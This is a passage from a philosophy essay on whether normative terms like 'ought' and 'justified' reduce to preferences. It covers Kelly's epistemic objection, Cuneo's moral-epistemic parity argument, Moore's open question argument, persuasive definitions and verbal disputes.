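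Another reply, which Müller and Díaz attribute to Cowie and Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen, appeals to aims that people *should* have. On Steglich-Petersen's view, evidence by itself only makes a belief permissible. A person ought to hold the belief if she also has a practical reason to find out the truth. For example, she may have a strong reason to find out whether a chemical she uses on her lawn harms the environment, even if she has never wondered about it. Steglich-Petersen accepts that failing to believe what the evidence supports about trivial matters is not seriously wrong.

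This seems right about trivial matters, since nobody has to form an opinion about Russell's hands. But it leaves out part of what people mean by "justified". Someone who believes that Russell was right-handed, despite strong evidence that he was left-handed, has an unjustified belief, even if they had no reason to think about the question. The reply also explains one "ought" by another. It could be part of a reduction to preferences only if a desire-based or idealised view is correct about which aims people should have.

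### A standard that a community needs

Hannon and Woodard accept that following the evidence doesn't always serve the believer's aims, and appeal instead to what people need collectively. Nobody can discover everything they need to know, so people depend on what others tell them. This is risky, because others may form beliefs carelessly or through wishful thinking. But if everyone forms beliefs by the same rules, each person can rely on what others say without checking all their evidence. Hannon and Woodard say that such rules, or epistemic norms, are "in force because they are enforced", and people enforce them by trusting those who follow them and giving less credit to those who don't.

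On this account, Daniel's belief is unjustified because it breaks a rule that people need each other to follow, whether or not breaking it would benefit him. This explains well why we don't excuse people for believing things that suit them. The account is still a form of instrumentalism, since the rules are meant to serve human ends.

Still, a community can enforce bad rules. Suppose that everyone in a village consults an oracle about the weather and distrusts anyone who doesn't. If a woman keeps careful records and concludes from them that the oracle is usually wrong, her belief is justified, even though she is breaking her neighbours' rule. Hannon and Woodard can answer that the village has chosen a poor means to a collective end, because consulting the oracle doesn't make people's testimony reliable. That seems right, but it means that her belief is justified by how well her way of forming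 beliefs leads to the truth, rather than by what the village enforces, and how well it does so doesn't depend on what anyone there prefers.

It is also unclear whether the rules give a reason to someone who gains nothing by following them. Michelle Dyke, who defends a similar view, thinks that people inherit reasons from the aims of groups they belong to. Hannon and Woodard claim only that other people can properly hold a person to the rules, even if she has no reason of her own to comply. The same is true of rules of etiquette, so a critic will say that Hannon and Woodard's account explains why people criticise Daniel but not why he has a reason to follow his evidence.

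### Asking people about Delaware's official drink

Müller and Díaz tested some of these replies in two surveys of people in the United States. In one story, Nancy has no desire to know Delaware's official drink, and a friend she knows to be very reliable tells her that it is milk. Participants tended to agree that the person in this story, or in one of two similar ones, ought to believe what she had learned. Their average agreement on a seven-point scale was about 5.5 in the first survey and 5.6 in the second.

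Those averages exclude the many participants who rejected important parts of the description. In the first survey, 109 of 189 participants gave at least one answer that didn't fit the case as Kelly intended it, as did 174 of 301 in the second. Most often, they thought the person in the story would rather have a true belief than a false one. So people may be less willing than philosophers to imagine someone who is completely indifferent to the truth.

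Müller and Díaz also asked participants which explanations they accepted. People who thought that Nancy ought to believe her friend also tended to think that she should *prefer* to go by the available information. When the researchers considered all the explanations together, only this one predicted the answers about what she ought to believe. The idea that ignoring the information might lead to bad decisions or further false beliefs, which the first survey tested, was not significantly related to those answers.

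Müller and Díaz think these results favour the reply about aims that people should have. But the evidence for it is weak, because "Nancy should prefer to believe in line with the information" is so close to "Nancy ought to believe it" that the same people would probably accept both, whatever they thought about aims. It is more informative that Kornblith's and Schroeder's explanations did poorly, though this bears on why people make these judgments, not on whether they are true.

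### Accepting a standard for belief

Expressivists can avoid Kelly's objection because they don't explain justification by the believer's aims. Gibbard's early account of rationality covered belief as well as action. On that account, to call a belief rational is, roughly, to express acceptance of norms that permit it. Hartry Field treats the judgment that a belief is reasonable as an evaluation of rules for forming beliefs. People may value a rule because it leads to the truth, but he doesn't think there is a further fact about whether the rule is justified. Matthew Chrisman has applied expressivism to knowledge. On his proposal, someone who says that Mara *knows* the debt is due expresses both a belief that Mara meets certain standards and acceptance of those standards.

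So when someone says that Max would be justified in believing that Lucia dies, what Max wants makes no difference. The speaker accepts a standard that permits people to believe what reliable witnesses tell them, and applies it to Max. Expressivists face the embedding problem for "justified" as they do for "wrong", and they can respond to it in the same ways.

The attitude can't be an ordinary preference about what people believe. Daniel's doctor may call his belief in recovery unjustified and still hope that he keeps it. Expressivists therefore have to say what accepting a standard involves, if not wanting people to meet it. One answer comes from Sinan Dogramaci's idea, which Hannon and Woodard take up, that people use words like "rational" to get each other to follow the same rules for forming beliefs, so that they can trust each other's testimony. By calling the belief unjustified, the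 doctor may be warning Daniel's family not to rely on it when they make plans. Dogramaci's idea doesn't require expressivism, but it gives expressivists a way to describe the attitude without using another normative word.

Clarke-Doane, in *Epistemic Non-Factualism and Methodology*, argues that settling the facts, even the epistemic facts, doesn't settle questions of intellectual policy. This parallels his argument that Mara could know what she ought to do and still have to decide what to do. Daniel's case supports the claim about belief up to a point, since he can know that a belief would be unjustified and still wonder whether to try to acquire it. But if he asks only whether he will recover, then once he accepts that he probably won't, he already has a belief about it and has nothing left to decide. Belief seems less like a choice than action does, which makes it harder to treat judgments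 about justification as plans.

### Cuneo's argument from belief to morality

Some philosophers use justified belief to defend moral realism. Cuneo (2007), in *The normative web*, argues as follows:

1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, such as facts about what people have reason to believe.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.
4. If there are moral facts, moral realism is true.
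5. So moral realism is true.

The usual argument for the first premise is that moral facts seem objectionable because they bind people regardless of what they want, and Kelly's cases suggest that epistemic facts do too. Anyone who rejects moral facts for this reason should then reject epistemic facts as well. Instrumentalists can deny this premise because they think reasons for belief depend on the aims of the believer or a community. Most other critics have to find a different contrast between moral and epistemic facts.

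Heathwood (2018), in *Epistemic Reductionism and the Moral-Epistemic Disparity*, finds a disparity between the meanings of moral and epistemic words by comparing two people. The first agrees that taking pleasure in someone's suffering is a pleasure but denies that it is good. Even someone who thinks all pleasure is good will find this view coherent. The second, Sally, sees that the streets are wet and agrees that, given everything she knows, it has very probably rained, but says it would not be reasonable for her to believe that it has. Heathwood thinks she sounds confused about what "reasonable" means. The best explanation is that a belief's being reasonable just *is* its being probable on the person's evidence, while no similar definition works for "good" or "wrong".

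If Heathwood is right, epistemic facts aren't mysterious even if moral facts are, and the first premise of Cuneo's argument loses its support. Heathwood is himself a non-naturalist about morality and says he doesn't welcome this result. His account reduces "justified" to something non-normative, but not to preferences, because what is probable on Max's evidence doesn't depend on what Max or anyone else prefers.

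Critics have looked for beliefs that are probable but unreasonable, or reasonable but improbable. Richard Rowland points out that being in one's office today makes it more probable that one will die there today, but hardly seems a reason to believe that one will. Heathwood thinks it is a reason, though a very weak one. A healthy man who is convinced that he will die in his office today is irrational, but he would be even more irrational if he weren't going there. Cuneo and Christos Kyriacou imagine a person who walks past a small sign saying that the next room contains a realistic painting of a table. She doesn't notice the sign, and then sees what looks like a table. She seems justified in believing that there is a table in front of her, although the sign makes this improbable. Heathwood replies that a sign she never noticed isn't part of *her* evidence.

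These are good replies, but a lottery is a harder case than Sally's. A ticket in a million-ticket lottery will almost certainly lose, but many philosophers think its owner isn't justified in believing outright that it will lose until she hears the result. Even if they are mistaken, they don't sound confused. Heathwood could say that she is justified in being extremely *confident* that it will lose, and he suggests something similar in reply to Rowland. He also stresses that he needs only some definition of this general kind to be right. Cuneo and Kyriacou's *Defending the Moral\Epistemic Parity* disputes his conclusion that realists must give up either Cuneo's argument or the open question argument.

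### Evidence without reasons

Christopher Cowie's *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015) offers error theorists a reply that works whether or not Heathwood is right. Suppose a departure board lists a train at 08:25. Everyone agrees that this is evidence that the train leaves then. The question is whether this evidence is the same thing as a reason to believe it, one that applies to people regardless of what they want.

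- If they are different, an error theorist can accept the evidence and deny that there is any such reason. Someone who already denies that torture is wrong is unlikely to be troubled by having to say this about a train.
- If they are the same, reasons for belief consist in facts about what makes what more probable. They bind people regardless of desire, but they aren't irreducibly normative, and irreducibility is what many error theorists find objectionable. So they could exist even if moral reasons don't.

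Cowie favours the first option. He compares evidence to the law. An unjust law can give someone a legal reason to do something terrible without giving her any genuine reason to do it. Similarly, he thinks evidence for a trivial claim counts in favour of its being *true*, but he doubts that it counts in favour of *believing* it. This is almost the opposite of Kelly's judgment about Russell, and Cowie admits that he is unlikely to persuade anyone who disagrees.

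On the second option, reasons for belief can apply to people regardless of what they want without being mysterious. The error theorist then can't reject moral reasons just because they apply in this way too, but must also show that they can't be reduced to anything else, which naturalists such as Boyd deny.

Murphy (2020), in *Why Epistemic Reductionism Won’t Save the Moral Error Theorist*, objects that error theorists can't reduce only epistemic concepts, because their arguments that moral concepts are irreducibly normative apply equally to epistemic ones. Campbell (2017), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore’s Paradox*, argues that nobody can coherently deny that there are irreducible reasons for belief, and compares the denial to remarks like "It's raining, but I don't believe it is". But such remarks can be true, since it often rains without the speaker believing it. Even if Campbell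 is right that the denial is absurd to assert, more argument is needed to show that it is false.

*No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025) concludes that recent objections do little to persuade people who already reject norms that bind regardless of desire. That seems a fair assessment of Cuneo's argument. The argument makes moral error theory harder to accept for someone who is sure that there are binding reasons for belief, but it gives someone who thinks there is only evidence and people's aims much less reason to change their mind.

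### Is the view self-defeating?

Suppose an instrumentalist gives Mara a good argument for instrumentalism, but she doesn't care whether instrumentalism is true. On some versions of the view, she then has no reason to accept it. People who deny that there are *any* reasons for belief have a more awkward problem, because if they are right, nobody has a reason to believe them. Cowie reports that Cuneo thinks they must accept this result, and also that no belief is justified and no argument is valid in the sense that its premises give evidence for its conclusion.

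The best answer distinguishes whether a theory is true, whether the evidence supports it, and whether a given person has a reason to believe it. Someone who denies that there are reasons for belief can still say that her theory is true and that good evidence supports it. She must deny that Mara has a reason to believe it, but this doesn't contradict anything else she says. She can also keep her view of arguments, since premises can make a conclusion probable without giving anyone a binding reason to believe it. Cowie notes that some error theorists, such as Jonas Olson, may also allow reasons that depend on what people want. If Mara wants to know what justification is, she has a reason of this kind to follow the evidence.

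An instrumentalist can say the same, and most people who argue about justification do want to know the answer. A reader who doesn't care about the answer is still a problem, but it is the same problem Kelly raises with the example of someone who doesn't care whether Russell was left-handed. The charge is more damaging to a version of instrumentalism on which all of a person's aims affect what she is justified in believing. Suppose Mara would be miserable if she stopped believing in objective reasons. On that version, she might be justified in dismissing every argument against them, however good. An instrumentalist who counts only the aim of believing the truth about the question avoids this result.

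Expressivists don't say that justification depends on preferences, so the charge doesn't apply to them in the same form. An expressivist who calls her theory justified is applying her own standards, and she can apply them to Mara whatever Mara prefers. If Mara accepts very different standards, the expressivist may be unable to persuade her without assuming what Mara denies. But a realist would be no more persuasive to someone who rejected all the usual standards of evidence.

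All these replies fail for someone who thinks that preferences also determine what counts as evidence for what. On that view, Mara might turn a good argument into a bad one by wanting its conclusion to be false, and the view's defenders couldn't say that the evidence supports it whether people like it or not. So someone who explains justification by preferences should accept that what the evidence supports doesn't depend on what anyone prefers. She can do this without accepting irreducible normative facts if, as Heathwood thinks, evidential support is a matter of probability. But she then has to explain why justification depends on anyone's aims at all, and not just on how probable the belief is on the person's evidence.

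## Whether defining a normative word settles the dispute

Most of these arguments would end quickly if we could define "ought" and "justified". Suppose "I ought to do this" means "this would satisfy my informed preferences". Mara could then learn what she ought to do by working out what she would prefer if she were informed. A friend who agreed that she would prefer not to repay, but still said she ought to, would be misusing English. G. E. Moore thought no definition of this kind could be correct.

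### Moore's argument

Moore gave his reasons in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He was writing about "good", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* points out that the argument works equally well for "ought". Against the definition above, it goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that "I ought to do X" means the same as "X would satisfy my informed preferences".
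2. If two phrases mean the same, anyone who understands both can see this by thinking about them. So "Keeping the money would satisfy my informed preferences, but ought I to keep it?" should be as silly a question as "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?"
3. The question isn't silly. Mara can be certain about her informed preferences and still wonder what she ought to do.
4. So the two phrases don't mean the same.
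5. Phrases with different meanings stand for different properties. So being what Mara ought to do is not the same property as satisfying her informed preferences.

Moore's own example was also about desire. He considered the view that to be good is to be "that which we desire to desire". We can ask whether it is good to desire to desire something, and Moore thought this question obviously doesn't mean "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire it?", since nobody has anything so complicated in mind. He allowed that everything we desire to desire might in fact be good. His argument required only that people understand what it would be to doubt this.

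In *Desiring to Desire*, Pigden traces the example to Bertrand Russell, who proposed the definition in an 1897 paper to the Apostles, a secret society at Cambridge. Moore converted Russell to his own view. But in 1989 David Lewis defended a theory very like Russell's original one, and supposedly introduced it by joking that he was the person Moore had warned people against.

### What is wrong with it, and what is left

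W. K. Frankena complained in 1939 that Moore couldn't assume that such definitions are mistakes. The open question argument seems to have the same fault, because anyone who accepts the definition will deny that the question about Mara is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* describes a version that avoids this. It starts from the weaker claim that the question *seems* open to people who know what the words mean, which a defender of the definition can accept. The simplest explanation is that the question seems open because it is. The strength of the argument then depends on how good the other explanations are.

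One reply is that a correct definition may not be obvious. English speakers say "a lovely old French clock" and never "a French old lovely clock", but few could state the rule they are following, and some might not recognise it if they heard it. Step 2 also implies that no correct definition could tell people anything new, since they could always see that it was correct. This problem is known as the paradox of analysis. The reply fits Yudkowsky's view of "should" well, since the definition he has in mind is too long for anyone to take in. It is less help to someone who thinks that "ought" means "would satisfy my informed preferences", because that phrase is short, and people who understand it still ask the question.

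Identities like that of water and H2O are a problem for step 5 because they show that phrases with different meanings can refer to the same property. According to Pigden, Bob Durrant pointed out in 1970 that Moore needs something like step 5 and that it is very doubtful. A philosopher who says only that the two phrases refer to the same property can therefore accept the argument through step 4 and reject step 5. She still has to explain what makes "ought" refer to that property, and Moral Twin Earth is a problem for such explanations. Lewis can't use this reply, because he described his theory as an analytic definition of value.

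Expressivists can explain the open question without positing a special property. Mara may accept that keeping the money would satisfy her preferences and not yet have decided in favour of keeping it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, non-cognitivists eventually benefited at least as much from Moore's argument as his own followers did. An error theorist can say that "ought" is meant to refer to an irreducible property, but nothing has that property. On Finlay's theory, the question may stay open because the end has changed. Once Mara knows what would serve her preferences, she naturally hears "But ought I to?" as a question about a different end, such as keeping her friend's trust.

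So the open question argument is good evidence that people don't ordinarily use "ought" as an abbreviation for a claim about their informed preferences. It isn't evidence against a reduction that makes no claim about meaning, and it doesn't help us choose between Moore, the expressivists and the error theorists. McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, says that the argument's most influential defenders now connect it with the practical role of ethical concepts in deliberation. This seems to be its best use, because after Mara has described her preferences she still has to decide what to do, and "ought" is one of the words she uses to do that.

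### Definitions that aren't meant to report usage

Moore's argument is about what people already mean. Richard Brandt could ignore it because he wasn't trying to describe ordinary usage. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he argued that ordinary normative words are too vague to ask clear questions with, and he proposed "reforming definitions" to replace them. On his proposal, we would ask what people would want after repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, even if that isn't what "good" means.

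Scientists also redefine words. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. The new definition did not change Pluto or prevent anyone from investigating its size. Whether someone calls Pluto a planet matters very little, but people do things because they think they ought to. Redefining "ought" may therefore change what they do without giving them any reason to do it.

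Charles Stevenson described this in *Persuasive Definitions* (1938). A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its emotional force, and its purpose, conscious or not, is to redirect people's attitudes. Stevenson imagined a community in which "cultured" means widely read and acquainted with the arts. People there admire these qualities, so the word becomes a compliment. Then somebody who cares more about imagination announces that "true" culture is imaginative sensitivity. He hasn't discovered anything about the word. He wants his listeners to transfer their admiration from reading to imagination, and the word helps him do it. (Stevenson didn't think that this was always wrong, but he did think people should notice when it is happening.)

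Ben might tell Mara that she *really* ought to do whatever would satisfy her informed preferences, and that she therefore ought to keep the money. If he is only redefining the word, he should be equally happy to use an invented one. He could say only that keeping the money is "prefful", meaning that it would satisfy her informed preferences. If he feels that this loses something, he was probably relying on the force that "ought" had before he redefined it. Brandt does better on this test than Ben, but doesn't fully pass it, since he hoped that people would guide their lives by the answers to his new questions. He therefore needs to give them a reason to do so, beyond the definition itself.

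### Does a definition make the view trivial?

An older argument against definitions, which Moore took from Henry Sidgwick, makes a similar point. Pigden calls it the Barren Tautology Argument and thinks people often confuse it with the open question argument. Russell illustrated it with a philosopher who defines "better" as "more evolved" and then recommends more evolved things because they are better. If the definition is correct, the philosopher has said only that more evolved things are more evolved, which is no reason to prefer them. A principle can't be true by definition and also tell people what to pursue. Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, therefore thought that Moore had exposed an inconsistency in some naturalists but had not disproved naturalism.

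Parfit used much the same argument against desire-based theories, which hold that people have most reason to do what would best fulfil their informed desires. This is supposed to be an important claim. But if "has most reason to do" just *means* "would best fulfil his or her informed desires by doing", the claim is only that what would best fulfil people's desires would best fulfil their desires. Parfit could accept that without giving up anything he believed about agony.

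Pigden answers that some definitions have a different purpose. Russell and Lewis wanted to understand why believing that something is good should move anyone to pursue it, and defining "good" in terms of desire helps to explain that. They weren't urging people to pursue whatever they desire to desire. The general principle may be a tautology and still be useful in this way. Moreover, only the general principle becomes trivial. "Mara has a reason to repay" would still be a claim about Mara that could be false.

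This is a good defence of the definition, but it creates a problem for desire-based theorists. Williams and Schroeder think they disagree with people who say that some reasons don't depend on desires. If the desire-based principle is true by definition, those people are confused about a word, and a desire-based theorist can correct only their use of it. Someone who wants to disagree with Parfit about what people have reason to do should therefore not treat the principle as a definition.

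Parfit had a separate argument against philosophers who accept that "ought" has its own meaning but say that it refers to the same property as some phrase about desires. In *On What Matters*, it goes roughly as follows:

1. A claim gives us substantive normative information only if it relates two different properties, for example by saying that acts with some natural property are also acts we ought to do.
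2. On this view, satisfying informed preferences and being what we ought to do are one property.
3. So the claim that we ought to do what satisfies our informed preferences gives us no such information.
4. But the claim is supposed to give us this information, so the view must be false.

The obvious reply to the charge of triviality is that "Water is H2O" also refers to one thing twice, yet chemists learned a great deal from it. Parfit answered that such statements do relate different properties. Chemists learned that the stuff with certain familiar features, such as filling rivers and falling as rain, has a certain composition. If a claim about "ought" is informative in the same way, people must already have recognised what they ought to do by some familiar feature. Parfit thought this feature would have to be normative, so the reduction would leave it out. A reductionist can say that this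 feature is natural too. Perhaps people recognise what they ought to do by the part that thoughts about it play in guiding choice and in blaming each other. That seems enough to answer the charge, though Parfit would deny that thoughts about what we ought to do are just thoughts that play this part.

Parfit also thought that normative facts are too different from natural ones for any reduction to succeed, which he called the normativity objection. He compared reduction to the suggestion that rivers might be sonnets. The objection has had a poor reception. *The World is Not Enough* (2019) reports that two critics, David Copp and Fleming, argue that it gives reductionists little reason to change their minds. The comparison will persuade only people who already see the two kinds of fact as Parfit did. An apparent difference doesn't rule out a reduction, since lightning and static electricity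 must once have seemed very different too.

### Do they mean the same by "normative"?

Parfit came to suspect that many of his opponents weren't disagreeing with him, because they used words like "normative" in a different sense. Finlay (2019), in *Defining Normativity*, thinks he was partly right. A word can have several closely related meanings that are easy to confuse, as when we call both a person and a salad healthy. Cognitivists tend to call a judgment normative because it is about normative facts. Expressivists don't think such judgments are about normative facts, and call them normative because of what they do, such as putting pressure on people's choices. So the two sides can agree that "Mara ought to repay" is a normative claim but mean different things by "normative".

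Finlay distinguishes a philosopher's official definition of a word from her "effective" definition, which determines what she is talking about. An official definition may be a theory about some shared subject. Eighteenth-century scientists, for example, disagreed about the composition of water but could all agree that it was the stuff in rivers and rain. A philosopher can discover that such a theory is mistaken, but she can't discover this about her effective definition, because if she gave it up she would be talking about something else.

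It is hard to know someone's effective definition of a word, and Finlay admits that guessing can be presumptuous, but it helps to watch how people respond to counterexamples. Suppose Ben says that a reason is whatever would serve an informed desire, and then hears about the woman who doesn't mind being in agony next month. If he starts to adjust his definition, he must have been trying to capture some other idea of what a reason is. If he says that she has no "reason" in his sense and that he has no interest in any other, he and Parfit may not be talking about the same thing. Sobel introduced an extra principle so that the woman would have a reason, and Schroeder took great trouble to explain why his aunt's reason to build a spacecraft sounds absurd. This suggests that neither has merely chosen a meaning for a word. Finlay, who is more hopeful than Parfit, thinks that philosophers with very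 different theories are often disagreeing about the same questions.

### Ought-1 and ought-2

Another way to test whether people really disagree is to replace "ought" with defined terms. Let "ought-1" mean "would do most to satisfy the person's own informed preferences", and let "ought-2" mean "is impartially best". "Best" is also a normative word, so let the impartially best act be the one with the highest average score on Harsanyi's method.

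In the earlier calculation, keeping the money scored higher for Mara, but repaying had the higher average for the three people affected. If those scores reflect informed preferences, Mara ought-1 to keep the money and ought-2 to repay it. Ann, who has been saying that Mara ought to repay, can accept both of these claims. So can Ben, who has been saying that she ought not to. If they still feel that they disagree, they might be disagreeing about

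- how English speakers use the word "ought",
- which of the two to act on, or
- whether any fact makes one of the two authoritative, so that someone who follows the other is making a mistake.

David Chalmers recommends a procedure like this in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). Roughly, a dispute is verbal if it arises only because people use some word differently. To find out, we forbid the word and see whether they can still find something to disagree about. If two people are arguing about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there, and we forbid "sound", they discover that they agree that the air vibrates and that nobody hears anything. But Ann and Ben can't say what remains of their dispute without using "should", "reason", "mistake" or some similar word.

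Ann and Ben's dispute may be only verbal, but the test can't show that by itself. Chalmers thinks some concepts may be so basic that people can really disagree using them even when nobody can restate the disagreement in other terms, and he considers the moral "ought" a plausible example. The test does show that the dispute isn't about Mara's preferences or her friend's, since Ann and Ben agree about those.

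### Arguing about how to use a word

The dispute about English usage seems the least important of the three, because knowing the answer wouldn't help Mara. Linguists could settle it by studying how people talk, and they would probably find that people use "ought" in both ways and in several others.

But people can also argue about how to use a word from now on, which David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call metalinguistic negotiation. In one of their examples, two people who know the same facts about the racehorse Secretariat argue about whether he was an athlete. One is in effect proposing to use "athlete" so that it covers horses, and the other is resisting, though neither explicitly talks about the word. The choice can matter because people honour those they call athletes. It matters more with "torture", since the law and public opinion treat torture very differently from rough handling.

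Ann and Ben may be doing the same. Each knows that Mara ought-1 to keep the money and ought-2 to repay it, but Ben wants the unnumbered "ought", with all its influence, to mean ought-1, and Ann wants it to mean ought-2. This explains how they can have a serious argument even if they mean different things by the word. But their argument isn't only about language, because to decide how to use "ought", they have to think about how they *ought* to use it, or what reason there is to use it one way. Ben might answer that they ought-1 to reserve it for ought-1, and Ann that they ought-2 to reserve it for ought-2, and both might be right. Plunkett and Sundell's account describes what people may be doing when they argue, but it doesn't answer the normative question they face.

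### Stipulating every meaning

In *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, published on the online rationality forum LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser argues that philosophers could avoid most of this by letting each speaker say what he or she means. He too starts with the falling tree. Nobody has to discover what "sound" really means, and he suggests treating moral words the same way. If Sam Harris says that by "better" he means "tends to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures", we can look for evidence about which societies do that. If the theologian William Lane Craig says that by "ought" he means "approved of by an essentially just and loving God", Muehlhauser replies that there is no God, so nothing fits the definition.

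If somebody then asks Moore's question, "But is it good?", Muehlhauser says the question is out of place, because the speaker has just said what he means by "good". This is a fair reply from someone who is defining the word for a particular conversation, but it is much less satisfying to Mara, who wasn't asking what Harris means.

A reply on the same forum, *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, argues that no such list of definitions captures what people use "ought" for. A person observes things, thinks about them and decides what to do, and can put each step into words. The last step is something like "I ought to do X", which doesn't mean "I think I ought to do X" or "I would think so if I were smarter". The post admits that this "ought" doesn't refer to anything that exists, but says this does no harm. It adds that other kinds of claim don't reduce to each other either. For example, the claim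 that a chair will still be there tomorrow isn't a claim about what anyone has seen so far, yet people don't dismiss it as meaningless. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we can check tomorrow whether the chair is still there.

The post also argues against definitions that appeal to better judgment. Suppose a substance is water if and only if Bob, given all the time and intelligence he wants, would decide that it is water. This may be true, but it can't be what Bob means by "water". To use it as his test, he would have to ask what he would decide, which would require asking the same question again, and so on. The argument works against the claim that "Mara ought to repay" means "Mara would *judge* that she ought to repay if she thought about it perfectly". It doesn't refute a definition in terms of what she would *want*, since a well-informed Mara can want to repay without first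 asking what "ought" means.

In the discussion below the post, Wei Dai makes a comparison that applies to both. Yudkowsky had proposed that questions about what one should value are questions about one's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what one would want if one knew more and thought better. Wei Dai points out that one could use a similar procedure to find the trillionth digit of pi, by working out what a better-informed version of oneself would say it was. The procedure might give the right answer, but "the trillionth digit of pi" doesn't mean "whatever this procedure would give".

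The pi example shows that a reliable way of finding an answer needn't define the question. But pi has an independent definition, as the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, so we can say what the procedure is for and when it would have gone wrong. Defenders of an idealised view dispute whether "ought" has any such meaning apart from what people would want. The comparison gives Yudkowsky's opponents a good way to explain what they believe, but it doesn't show that they are right.

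Wei Dai also doubts that "morality" is like "sound". People readily agree that "sound" can mean either of two things. But if an egoist stipulates that "right" means "serves my interests" and then calls a murder right, someone who believes in divine commands will not say "Well, that's true". Wei Dai thinks a closer comparison is with an old dispute about fire, in which some chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston and others believed that they combine with oxygen. If a believer in phlogiston had said "By 'fire' I mean the release of phlogiston", this wouldn't have ended the disagreement, and the definition would have been a mistake about fire. In Finlay's terms, it would have been an official definition and not an effective one.

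Stipulating a definition can even hide a disagreement. Wei Dai imagines two board members of an institute debating which kind of AI it should build. One says it should build an AI that follows certain moral rules, and the other says it should build one that aims at the best consequences. If each defines "should" by a favourite theory, both statements are true. But the institute still has to build something, and they still want different things. Wei Dai suggests that a disagreement is substantive if it implies a difference in what to do in at least one possible circumstance. By this standard, Ann and Ben disagree if they would act differently in Mara's place, however well they understand each other's definitions.

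Muehlhauser accepted part of the criticism. After talking with Wei Dai, he expanded his post to warn readers against assuming that a definition they have stipulated for "ought" matches what they really mean by it. He suspects that no such definition ever does. He had always regarded stipulation as only half of the job. The other half, which he calls "empathic metaethics", is to help people who don't know what they mean, by working out which mental processes produced their question. Wei Dai objected that we might have a complete account of these processes and still not know what would make an answer correct. For example, a simple chatbot can produce the sentence "Murder is wrong", but a programmer who examined its code wouldn't find a list of conditions under which the sentence is true.

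### Is one "ought" authoritative?

Some philosophers think there is no further fact to find. Case, in *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False*, quotes Copp's view that neither morality nor self-interest overrides the other. When they conflict, there are facts about what a person morally ought to do and about what she ought to do for her own sake, but no fact about what she simply ought to do (ought *simpliciter*). On such a view, once Ann and Ben agree about ought-1 and ought-2, they agree about everything there is to know. Case argues that the view is false. Broome would agree, since he thinks there is a final "ought" that takes everything into account.

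In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) argues that a final "ought" might not help. Suppose one community settles what to do by asking what people ought-1 to do, and another by asking what they ought-2 to do. Each knows the facts that its own word is about. As with Clarke-Doane's "ought-twin", neither can show that its own word is the one to follow just by using it. Eklund uses this problem to separate realists who are content to say that both sets of facts exist independently of what anyone thinks from "ardent realists", who want reality itself to favour one set over the other.

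Eklund doubts that anyone can explain what this favouring would be. Suppose an ardent realist says that ought-2 is "privileged". If "privileged" is a normative word, meaning perhaps that people ought to be guided by ought-2, the other community can have a rival word, "privileged*", that applies to ought-1. If it is a descriptive word, it doesn't seem to be what Mara wants to know about, since she could learn that ought-2 has some descriptive feature and still wonder whether to follow it.

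The ardent realist might instead deny that the two communities are possible, arguing that any word people use to settle what to do must, because of this use, refer to the same property. At least one of the communities would then have false beliefs about what its own word applies to. This would solve the problem, but it is mysterious how a word's role in guiding action could pick out one property rather than another. In Eklund's view, a similar problem would remain even if it did. Another community might have no word with quite the role of "ought" and might organise its decisions with a different set of concepts. We could then ask which set to use, but we would again have to ask in one community's terms.

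Camil Golub argues that expressivists can do better than realists because they can treat the choice between the two words as an ordinary normative question and argue for one side. Eklund replies that realists can do this too. If arguing is enough to show that reality favours ought-2, realists don't need expressivism, and if it isn't, expressivism doesn't add what is missing.

Clarke-Doane and Olle Risberg favour a more limited expressivism, and Eklund leaves open whether it is plausible. On this view, there may be facts about what Mara ought-1 to do and what she ought-2 to do, but she answers the question of what *to do* by deciding, because it is not about a further fact. This explains why a question seems to remain once every term is defined, and why no definition answers it. A realist will object that Mara could make a decision by tossing a coin, but she is trying to make the right one.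 Eklund also mentions that the problem may return, with a rival question of what to do* alongside the question of what to do. It is hard to see how that could trouble Mara, though, since she has no second decision left to make once she has sent her friend the 500 pounds.
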